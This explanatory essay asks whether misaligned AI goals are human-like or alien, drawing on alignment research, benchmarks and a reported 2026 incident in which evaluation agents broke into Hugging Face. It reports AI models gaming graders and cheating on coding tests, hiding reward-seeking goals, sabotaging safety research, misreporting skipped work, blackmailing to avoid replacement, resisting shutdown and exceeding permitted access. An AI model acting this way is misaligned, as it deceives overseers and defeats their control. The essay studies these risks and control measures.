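In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents were involved, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026).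 According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

This incident is a serious problem for the view that unusual goals lead only to weak pursuit. Very few people have ever cared how one particular scorer worked, yet the agents kept up a coordinated effort for days and did real damage. It is less of a problem for the view that skills come from human text, since people have written a great deal about computer security. We also can't tell from the incident how much of the agents' skill came from text and how much from reinforcement learning. METR's conclusion about the motive is a reconstruction, and an agent may want to understand a scorer only because it wants a high score.

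### Different scores, different faults

Byrnes suggests that each kind of training produces its own kind of misalignment. He distinguishes between what models learn from text and what they learn by seeking different kinds of approval.

| Kind of training | What the training favours | Misalignment Byrnes expects |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Matching what comes next | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite |
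| Approval from people | Answers that people prefer | Flattery |
| Automatic checks | Passing tests or matching an answer key | Ruthless literalism, like a genie that grants the exact wish |
| Approval from another AI | Answers that an AI judge likes | Trickery wherever the judge is easy to fool |

In 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Byrnes blames this on imitation, since the chatbot hadn't been through reinforcement learning. He sees ruthless literalism in the Hugging Face incident and trickery in Greenblatt's experiences. Models now go through several kinds of training, so he expects them to guess which kind of scoring they face and behave accordingly. That would explain why nostalgebraist and Greenblatt have such different experiences with similar models.

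Byrnes presents the scheme as speculative and says he isn't a heavy user of language models. The categories also overlap. A commenter objected that flattering a person and fooling an AI judge are much the same trick, and Byrnes agreed that they could be combined. Another overlap can arise when developers train one model to imitate another's work. If the original model learned to be ruthless from automatic checks, its imitator can learn to be ruthless too.

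Still, the scheme is useful here because the persona account deals mainly with the first kind of training. The other three kinds reward a model for succeeding at something, which gives it practice. Byrnes's rule of thumb is that the more developers use one kind of training, the more they get the kind of misalignment it produces. If so, the growth of reinforcement learning should make misaligned goals more likely to be ones that models have practised pursuing.

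### Is chasing a score alien?

Score-seeking looks very human at first. Students cram for exams and forget the material afterwards, salespeople book orders early to meet a quarterly target, and scientists split one result into three papers. People have written a lot of advice on how to do these things, so a model that seeks high scores could draw on human experience as well as its own training.

But people usually want a good score for what it brings. A student wants the degree, the job or a parent's approval, and would lose interest in the exam if none of these depended on it. A model that wanted a high score for its own sake would have a stranger final goal, especially if it only cared about the current task, and it might do anything to get a score that nobody would ever use. Its methods could be strange too. For example, it might work out what kind of prose a language model rates highly,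 which students haven't generally had to do.

Score-seeking is a familiar idea and often calls for familiar methods, but it is fairly alien as a final goal. Whether it counts as human-like or alien matters less for competence than it would for a goal the model had never practised, since reinforcement learning trains the model to get high scores either way. The classification matters more for the traits that come with the goal, because a model that understands cheating as something a certain kind of person does might take on that person's other faults.

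The evidence is mixed. In the interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks when Anthropic trained it in a realistic setting. It became broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic gave it real code to work on. In its private reasoning, it sometimes planned to hide from users that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible. But *RL creates split personas* describes a model that learned to exploit its graders without turning malicious in other settings. The member of Højmark's team who replied to nostalgebraist also said earlier tests on OpenAI models had found misaligned actions but no sign of a "bad boy" persona.

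Evans's position allows for both results. According to Qureshi's summary, he thinks most sophisticated agency in today's models comes from personas rather than a hidden alien agent, but that reward hacking may come from a drive for reward that isn't fully part of the Assistant. The model that planned to hide its goal from users seems to have made the drive part of its character, while the model with the split persona seems to have kept it separate. If the drive can stay separate, giving the Assistant a better character might not change it, and the model could still use all of the Assistant's skills to satisfy it.

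## Whether a human-shaped or an alien goal is easier to make safe

A misaligned goal is less dangerous if developers can find and remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would achieve an undetected human-shaped goal 90% of the time and an undetected alien one 30% of the time. If developers miss 10% of human-shaped goals and 80% of alien ones, the human-shaped goal succeeds 9% of the time and the alien goal 24%. The human-shaped goal would then be safer, even though the model is three times as likely to achieve it if undetected.

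### Agents with readable goals

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that people can predict and correct an agent more easily if they can read what it wants. Their argument concerns *language agents*, in which a program stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action. In one experiment they describe, an agent named Sam Moore woke up in a simulated town with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours to vote for him. People could have learned why he was doing this by reading the goal in his file.

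They contrast this with older agents that learned only from reward. One team tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another agent learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce, and it kept hoarding them when there were more than it could use. A language agent would know that flipping a brick isn't stacking it and that the extra keys are useless.

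To show how much this could matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk that AI with general human-level ability escapes control and ruins humanity's future. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier events had happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the first three by a lot in one version and more cautiously in another.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Cautious reduction |
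|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet situations that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The reductions are illustrative and weren't measured. The argument also has a gap, because the sentences in the file are prompted goals, and a goal that training put into the model's weights wouldn't appear there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider this case by imagining a future GPT-10 that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own ends. They reply that nobody tells the language model its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. They add that it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory,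 where people could read it.

The first reply no longer works, since developers now train models to act as agents and the models correctly represent themselves as agents. The second is better, but it assumes the notes are honest. Greenblatt's models wrote readable reports that played down how much work they had skipped.

Developers could also search inside the network for familiar traits such as ambition, as Marks and colleagues hope to do. OpenAI's "misaligned persona" feature shows that this can work. Anthropic's team also sees human-like patterns in how assistants represent their own behaviour. Carlsmith counts such findings as some evidence that models aren't thoroughly alien, but he warns that they suffer from serious selection effects. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it. If a feature stood for an alien goal, those passages might seem unrelated,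 and the researchers would move on to a feature they could name.

### Changing the stories

If models take their goals from characters in text, developers could change those goals by changing the text. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* describes personas as an especially tractable way to steer how models behave in situations they weren't trained on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI.

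Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed documents that mentioned AI or evil machines, about 9% of the total. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus extra documents about AIs facing a temptation, which made up about 1% of their training. The AIs behaved well in one model's extra documents and badly in the other's. Other language models wrote these extra documents, almost 15 million of them, as news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

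The team then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before post-training.

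| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect that spread to questions they didn't cover. The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. With the bad stories, the model went from choosing the bad option slightly less than half the time to choosing it about half the time, which is what chance would produce, and the stories made no difference on the held-back questions.

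After all four models had the same post-training, the one that had read good stories still did best. When instructed to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it chose the bad option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read bad stories also did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily when a model already has a clear picture of it.

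Adding good stories only in the last tenth of the base model's training brought most of the benefit, and average scores on seven ability tests fell by at most four percentage points. But a multiple-choice answer may only show what the model expects an AI in a story to do.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers at OpenAI tested whether the effect reaches further. They started with a pre-trained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good stories and another on 230,000 bad ones, and gave a third no stories. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the stories.

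On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three mostly chose well. On five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on good stories and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same. The good stories made a model less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. But the copy trained on bad stories did better on a test of lasting concern for people's well-being.

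Both copies trained on stories scored at least as well on the chat tests as the copy trained on none. Training on stories about AI misbehaviour may have helped, and whether the AI in them gave in to temptation may have mattered less.

The final tests were agentic. Some gave the model a chance to break rules secretly, and others gave it coding problems it could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three copies didn't differ significantly, and further reinforcement learning affected the results more than the stories did.

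The coding result matters most for comparing kinds of goal, because cheating on tests is what we would expect from a model that has learned to seek a high score, and stories about honest AIs had no clear effect on it. So more text may easily change a goal learned from text but not one learned from reward. OpenAI's researchers describe the results as early and negative, and they tried only one collection of stories, added after pre-training. Using more stories, or adding them earlier, might have a longer-lasting effect.

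### Giving the model an excuse

Developers can also try to control how a model generalises from its own bad behaviour. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove it before anyone uses the model. Bad behaviour on request is little evidence of a malicious character, so this can limit emergent misalignment while keeping training data that also teaches something useful.

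The instruction has to make sense of the behaviour, so a meaningless label doesn't work. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to invent a word and teach the model what it meant. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents that used the new word as the name of a quarantine mode in which AIs misbehave for safety research.

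In one document, a user has jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights. The AI blames sore muscles and recommends rest and ibuprofen. According to a note that follows, the AI gave this answer only because it was in quarantine mode, and would normally tell the user to get emergency help.

Next, the team trained the model on 18,447 conversations full of risky advice about money, health and extreme sports, with an instruction saying the model was in quarantine mode. In some versions, the advice was also in German, capital letters, verse or Shakespearean English. These styles represented the harmless things a developer might want the model to learn from flawed data.

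The team then tested the model without the new word. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions but not the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model still carried over the writing styles. Documents about AIs that deceive people or help criminals also reduced risky advice, so the documents didn't have to describe the exact fault.

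However, the method didn't work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Instructions similar to the quarantine ones could also bring back the bad behaviour, even without the new word. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall. It reduced risky advice more, did about as well on the broader tests and preserved more of the writing styles.

The invented word appeared in no human text until the researchers wrote some. If an alien goal is hard to control because nobody has written about it, developers could describe the goal themselves and give the model a concept to attach it to. But they would have to notice the goal first. Inoculation depends on knowing roughly what kind of bad behaviour the training data contains, and an alien goal that usually looks like helpfulness might never make anyone suspicious.

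### Characters smarter than anyone

All of these methods rely on characters or concepts that people can describe, which may not be enough for an AI far more intelligent than any person. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* illustrates the problem with the example of a robot that is making coffee and finds a baby in its way. A kind character can make the model less likely to think of kicking the baby aside, and more likely to reject the idea if it does.

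A superintelligent AI would have to judge plans involving things that no human has a concept of. Text about kind people may not determine how a kind character would judge them. People who became superintelligent would also face new concepts, but they would adjust their values through human learning and reflection. The AI would instead develop through training on a vast number of scored programming and mathematics problems. According to the essay, such different processes would probably lead to different values, even if the assistant's character starts out good.

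One commenter pointed out that humans who enhanced themselves would have no benevolent superintelligence to imitate either, so the problem isn't specific to AI characters. Another commenter thought the essay imagined too sudden a change, because developers can alternate between training a model's abilities and training its character, so its motives should mostly persist as it gets smarter.

The essay's author replied that reinforcement learning would wear away the parts of a model that learned to imitate people. A model might usually reason about as well as a person with an IQ of 160, but closer to 120 on some attempts and 200 on others. Training strengthens whatever produced the best attempts. The imitative parts are most active in the weaker attempts, because text contains many examples of people with an IQ of 120 and almost none of people with an IQ of 200.

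This worry is plausible for reasoning ability, but less clearly so for character. A mathematician can adopt a method of proof that no one has used before and still be kind to her students. Nobody has measured whether this kind of training weakens the parts of a network that matter for kindness.

The best reply, from a third commenter, accepts the essay's argument but proposes a more limited use for personas. The commenter suggested that developers should aim for trustworthy AI safety researchers of about human ability, since text describes plenty of people like that. Large numbers of these AI researchers could then work out how to make a superintelligence safe. But this kind of research is hard to check, and Greenblatt found that models oversell their work on hard-to-check tasks.

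### Refusing instead of wanting the right things

Carlsmith also hopes to get safety research from AIs of intermediate ability, and he thinks this could work even if their motives are alien. He was answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that an AI with strange drives would most want a future that is worthless to people, and that a superintelligent one could bring it about. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, but he was speaking only for himself.

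Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can. Even a slightly wrong goal could ruin the future if a powerful enough AI pursued it without limit. But he wants developers to build an AI that follows instructions and rejects *rogue* options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than one they would trust to run the universe. The motive to reject such options concerns what the AI does now, much as an honest person refuses to lie and doesn't first calculate how many lies the world will contain as a result.

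He illustrates the difference with an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts match throughout training but differ in some unusual cases. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, also disagree about a few strange cases, but that doesn't mean Bob will lie the next time something unusual happens. Similarly, the schmonest AI might refuse every dangerous lie it has the chance to tell.

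Carlsmith thinks refusing rogue actions is more like recognising cats than like making the most catlike image possible. A program can recognise a cat in an unfamiliar photograph even if it sees cats differently from people. A slightly wrong concept of a cat could matter much more when the program has to make the most catlike image, because the highest-scoring image may score highly only because of an error in the concept.

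A determined AI could also exploit the flaws in its refusals by trying many plans. If schmonesty wrongly permits one dangerous plan in 1,000, an AI that tries up to 1,000 independent dangerous plans has about a 63% chance of finding one that is permitted. An alien conscience makes this problem worse, but Carlsmith, who takes it seriously, notes that even an AI with a perfectly human conscience would be affected.

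His answer is to combine refusal with security measures that leave the AI few ways to go rogue. Developers would also have to give the refusals the right weight. An AI that gave honesty too little weight would lie when it had enough to gain, but one that put honesty above everything else might be useless, because any statement has some chance of being false.

Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make an AI harder to predict. Developers can safely test it only in situations where it has no real chance to take over, and then have to guess how it will behave when it does have that chance. If the AI refused rogue options for the same reasons a person would, developers would have another reason to trust it. An alien long-term goal could also lead the AI to deliberately behave well during the tests. Carlsmith finds the situation extremely scary and thinks developers should try very hard not to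 depend on AIs with motives like these.

Image classifiers are less reassuring here than Carlsmith suggests. They are useful despite some mistakes because mislabelling a cat usually does little damage. He agrees that AIs that could destroy the world must meet a far higher standard, but nobody knows whether current methods can reach it.

### Has an AI gone rogue for a strange goal?

Carlsmith is optimistic partly because, by November 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal. Models had deceived people, tried to copy themselves and resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognisable reasons, such as trying to be helpful or slipping into another familiar character. A few cases might have reflected a drive for power or survival, and he warned that the evidence could change quickly.

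Events in 2026 weakened this observation without overturning it. The Hugging Face break-in did real damage, and the agents' main motive seems to have been an odd one, to understand how a scorer worked. According to a post by Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit their tests in order to raise their score.

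But Carlsmith was thinking especially of long-term goals, such as filling the world with something people would find worthless. Wanting a score may involve no plans beyond the current task. The agents in the break-in were also taking a hacking test, so their instructions already pointed them towards breaking into computers. The break-in still shows that a strange motive can be dangerous without a long-term plan, as long as the agent has the skills and finds a way out of the test, though this isn't the case that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

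The lack of clear cases of alien goals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people look for motives they understand when they explain what an AI did. "It wanted to finish the task" fits many actions, so a model that pursued a pattern in its training data that people have no name for might well be recorded as trying too hard to be helpful.

### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

Developers might not have to remove a strange goal if they can easily satisfy it. Alex Mallen proposes this in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. He compares such goals to hunger, which makes people lie and steal when they are starving but not when they can buy lunch. If a model wants a grader to record a high score, the developers can record one.

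If a model wants high scores, developers would promise it a nearly perfect score on each task unless they caught it undermining their control. They could add a small bonus for good work. These scores wouldn't have to affect the model that people use, so they wouldn't teach it bad habits.

A simple rule shows why this could help. Suppose the model gets everything it wants if it successfully takes control and nothing if it fails. Taking control then looks worthwhile only if:

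P(takeover succeeds) > P(developers keep their promise) × share of its wants they promise to meet

Suppose the model is 95% sure that the developers will keep their promise. If they offer half of what it wants, a 48% chance of success is enough to tempt it. If they offer 99%, it needs a chance of about 94%. The model's trust matters as much as the size of the offer. If it thinks the developers are only 50% likely to keep their promise, even the 99% offer stops working once the model's chance of success passes 50%.

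On this approach, how easily and safely developers can satisfy a goal matters more than whether the goal is human. Revenge and unlimited power are typical human goals that no developer could safely grant, while a high score is a strange final goal that takes almost nothing to satisfy. A commenter on the proposal asked why developers shouldn't deliberately give models an easily satisfied goal, such as keeping a tungsten cube on the desk of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The commenter would have each year count for about 21% less than the one before, so half of the total value comes in the first three years. The model would then have less reason to seize control to protect the cube for a million years.

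In April 2026 Mallen suggested something similar for models that cheat. Developers would channel the cheating into a single "spillway" motivation, which they could then satisfy when they use the model. If the rest of the model's character is decent, it might do more honest work once it has nothing to gain by cheating.

The first difficulty is finding out what a model wants. When Mallen explained the idea to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it a choice of rewards, it reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation in one conversation and refused both options in another. It generally denied having preferences of its own, which may be true or may be something it has learned to say. Another difficulty is that a satisfied model might become lazy. Mallen also doesn't expect payments to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity and sure it would win.

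Mixed motives are a more serious problem. Suppose a model mostly wants a high score but also has a slight wish for power. Once it is sure of a high score, the wish for power influences its actions more, though fear of losing the score may still hold it back. Developers would therefore need to look for signs of ambition before spending money on anything else.

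## Whether reasoning models have narrowed the gap

Models may not stay weak at pursuing alien goals. GPT-4's low scores on rare ciphers and base-9 sums date from 2023. Since then, developers have trained *reasoning models*, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. These models may be able to come up with plans they have never seen.

### Why reasoning could help, and why it might not

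GPT-4 almost never decoded text written in a shift cipher of 12. A model that answers immediately has to rely on the little it picked up about this rare cipher in pre-training. A model that reasons can write out the alphabet and count back 12 places from each letter, which breaks the unfamiliar task into many familiar steps. It can also reread the decoded sentence and redo any word that looks wrong.

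This could work for goals too. A model whose goal is to make the number of open windows in Lisbon equal the number of unread letters in Oslo can work out, without instructions, that it needs to count both, find the difference, and get that many windows opened or shut. If this does work for goals, a model's competence at an alien goal depends mostly on how well it reasons, and will grow as its reasoning improves.

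But training a model to reason may also give it new habits. Much of this training uses problems with answers that a program can check, such as competition mathematics. On exam questions, it usually helps to recognise the type of question and use the standard method, and to treat a strange phrase as a misprint rather than a trap. Reinforcement learning would strengthen both habits because they tend to produce correct answers. A model with these habits might think about an alien goal for a long time and still pursue the nearest familiar one.

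### The first test

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study with a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The new model improved most on the rare tasks. GPT-4 had correctly joined the second letters of a list of words 3% of the time, while o1 did so 99.9% of the time. On all five pairs of tasks they retested, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one.

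Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists to sort in which every word began with "i", so it had to compare at least the second letters. It then did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, they used stranger sentences. o1 decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the sentences were ordinary, but it did better on the more common shift of 13 when they were stranger.

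Accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

o1 also worked harder on some rare tasks. It used far more tokens to decode the rarer cipher and to join second letters, even though its accuracy was nearly the same as on the common versions. On the other three pairs it used about the same number for both. So part of the gap had moved from accuracy to effort, which still costs an agent time and money. It may cost some reliability too, since Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer.

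McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why o1 still favoured the familiar. It may prefer likely text as it writes out its reasoning, or it may choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their conclusions look. Choosing by plausibility would especially hinder a model pursuing an alien goal, because a good plan for such a goal ends in a situation that looks like a mistake.

### Models that correct the question

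Some later reasoning models did worse on unusual problems than similar models that didn't reason. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known mathematics questions and puzzles to make 164 new ones. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model reasoned that the infertility must be temporary, which turned the puzzle back into the famous Fibonacci puzzle. The text of another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and the model treated this as a typo.

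The researchers compared seven pairs of models with and without training for long reasoning. Some pairs were the same model with its reasoning switched on or off. The table shows how often six of the pairs solved the altered puzzles. It leaves out OpenAI's models because the reasoning ones were small "mini" versions.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
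| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

Misreading the puzzles doesn't explain the largest drops. Another language model judged whether each attempt showed an understanding of the altered conditions. Qwen3-32B understood them in 96% of attempts with reasoning and 84% without. But when it understood them, it reached the right answer only 38% of the time with reasoning, compared with 74% without.

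To see where the reasoning went wrong, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph with two worked solutions, one to the familiar problem and one to the altered version:

Contamination = paragraphs closer to the familiar solution / all paragraphs

Contamination made little difference to accuracy until it reached about 40%, and then accuracy fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, contamination tended to get worse as the reasoning went on.

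The researchers also tried stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens. This raised its accuracy from 30% to 51% on altered questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but lowered it from 73% to 29% on the original, familiar questions.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that reasoning closes the gap, because most of the altered puzzles are very easy once the solver accepts the odd condition. Long reasoning can help little on an easy puzzle, and it gives the model many chances to make a mistake. When one detail of a famous puzzle has been changed, a model could also reasonably guess that the change is a misprint. Reminders to take the AIME questions as written helped, but they raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only to between 36% and 43%.

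If goals work the same way, models are most likely to "correct" a goal that differs slightly from a familiar one. An agent told to keep a company's profit at exactly zero might assume the instruction was a mistake and start maximising profit. The goal about windows and letters is less likely to be changed this way because it doesn't closely resemble any other goal. A model also couldn't dismiss a trained-in goal as a misprint.

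### Changing the rules of arithmetic

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning to train two small models on mathematics problems. They then replaced a real mathematical rule in some test problems with a false one and told the models to use it. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. In one problem that changed the order of operations, the model still used the normal order.

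Faulty questions probably explain little of the drop, since three PhD students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable. The main results show that these models were rigid after reinforcement learning, but they don't include the models' scores on the altered problems before it, so the training could have made them more rigid, less rigid or neither.

Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments does compare models before and after training. They trained the models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on others that were increasingly different. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar problems but lost 2.5 on the least similar. The smaller model gained 2.25 points on the most similar and lost 3.75 on the least similar. We would expect this pattern if training had taught habits that work only on familiar problems. However,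 each test set had 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems.

### Checkers with a different goal

The studies so far changed the task but not what the model was trying to achieve. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) comes closer to changing the goal, because its 35 games include both ordinary checkers and a version called "checkers-newgoals". Four models received the complete rules of each game in a formal language and attempted four tasks. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers, with ordinary checkers first and the new-goals version second.

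| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 100, 100 | 95, 100 | 85, 90 | 25, 15 |
| List every legal move | 80, 75 | 30, 20 | 5, 25 | 0, 0 |
| Give the position after five moves | 65, 85 | 55, 55 | 40, 15 | 0, 0 |
| Choose five legal moves and give the position | 85, 95 | 40, 45 | 25, 5 | 0, 0 |

The new-goals version was ahead in six of 16 comparisons, behind in five and level in five. At first sight, the models seem to handle a changed goal as well as the usual one.

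But none of these tasks requires a model to pursue the goal. What counts as winning doesn't affect which moves are legal or where the pieces end up, and even when the models chose their own moves, their instructions allowed random ones. A player who had no idea how to win either game could therefore get full marks. The same is true of the study's "suicide" versions of Connect Four and Othello, in which, by convention, a player tries to lose the ordinary game. The scores are evidence about following rules, and the differences between them are noisy because each score seems to come from only about 20 attempts.

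Świechowski and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on familiar words by renaming everything in the rules. With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct position after five moves 73% of the time. This fell to 64% when the names were replaced with random strings and 52% when they were replaced with unrelated dictionary words. GPT-OSS 120B, a weaker model, fell from 39% to 8% with random strings and 1% with dictionary words. Both models did worse with the dictionary words, which were misleading, than with the meaningless strings.

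The models also corrected rules that seemed wrong, as they did in the puzzles. In a game about farming, the designers had left out the rule that a player who buys one commodity loses any other they hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when the researchers asked about it, but when the models simulated the game, they applied the missing rule anyway.

### Newer models and tests that are too easy

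In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) asked models to win at tic-tac-toe, keeping its goal but disguising the game. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30.

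Of the six small and medium-sized models tested, three chose the best move more often in this disguised version than in ordinary tic-tac-toe, two chose it less often, and one did equally well in both. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries, yet 99% of its moves were optimal, so it seems to have worked most of them out from the rules. As with o1, harder disguises took more tokens.

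Rada and Lisý left the strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, out of this comparison because they already played the two disguised games, tic-tac-toe and Nim, almost perfectly. These games were *saturated*, meaning the models' scores were too close to the maximum to tell the models apart. Yet all three lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a program that searches ahead by playing out random games. Disguising Connect Four would show whether familiarity helps these models in a game they play badly, but the researchers didn't try it.

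Averages can also hide a gap. Chen and colleagues trained five models on problems of different difficulty. The models' average scores were nearly identical, but their scores on the hardest problems differed greatly.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) tested models on 50 computer-generated betting games that they could not have studied in advance. On the 27 games that the researchers could solve exactly, five frontier models broke even against perfect play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, made a decision as good as any alternative 99.1% of the time. This is strong evidence that the best models can plan in a game they have never seen. But winning chips is a very familiar goal, and the hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how far from perfect the models were on those.

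Astra did much worse at retrograde chess, in which the solver works out how a position could have arisen. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) reports that it failed 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 with code. It rejected histories that were possible and treated temporary obstructions as permanent. Pricope suggests that the web contains too few explanations of this kind of reasoning. That may be right, but these problems are hard for people too, and 12 tasks with two attempts each can't show whether Astra failed because such explanations are rare or because the problems are difficult.

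There seems to be no published 2026 test that scores frontier models on how well they achieve a reversed or invented objective. The betting games could easily be adapted into one. If both players tried to lose as many chips as possible, the cards and legal moves would stay the same, and the existing method for calculating perfect play could also be used for the new goal. The researchers could then check whether Astra still made the best decision 99% of the time.

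### The gap, the ratio and the floor

There are three ways to measure whether models are catching up on rare, unfamiliar tasks, and one can show improvement when another doesn't. The *absolute gap* is the score on common tasks minus the score on rare ones. The *relative gap* is the ratio of the two scores, and the *floor* is the score on rare tasks alone.

| Model and task | Common | Rare or altered | Absolute gap | Rare as a share of common |
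|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, joining letters | 76% | 3% | 73 points | 4% |
| o1, joining letters | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 99.9% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 64.2% | 36.0% | 28.2 points | 56% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 74.8% | 41.2% | 33.6 points | 55% |

From GPT-4 to o1, the floor, the absolute gap and the ratio all improved. But the larger of the two mathematics models has a higher floor than the smaller one, a wider absolute gap and almost the same ratio. Depending on which measure they chose, someone could use these results to argue that greater ability makes the problem better, worse or no different.

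The absolute gap has clearly shrunk on the tasks that McCoy and colleagues used in 2023, but it widened again when they made the tasks harder. Results on the altered puzzles suggest that the gap may have grown for some 2025 models, though nobody has repeated that test on the strongest models of 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the relative gap has closed, because when scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks are both near 100%, their ratio is too, even if the error rates differ greatly. A hypothetical model that succeeds at 99.5% of familiar steps and 98% of unfamiliar ones has a ratio of 98.5%, but it makes four times as many mistakes on the unfamiliar steps. If a plan has 50 steps and each must work the first time, the model would complete a familiar plan 78% of the time and an unfamiliar one 36% of the time. Świechowski and colleagues found a gap that also grew with the number of steps.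 Replacing the names in the rules with placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 9 percentage points after one move and 18 after ten.

The clearest improvement is in how well models pursue alien goals, at least when they have explicit rules and time to think. This also matters most for the danger from such goals, because the harm depends on how well a model pursues the goal it has, not on how much better it would pursue another. A model that is good at seizing power for an alien goal is dangerous even if it would be better at seizing power for revenge. But a model needs a rule before it can reason from one, and it may not have one if it can't put its goal into words.

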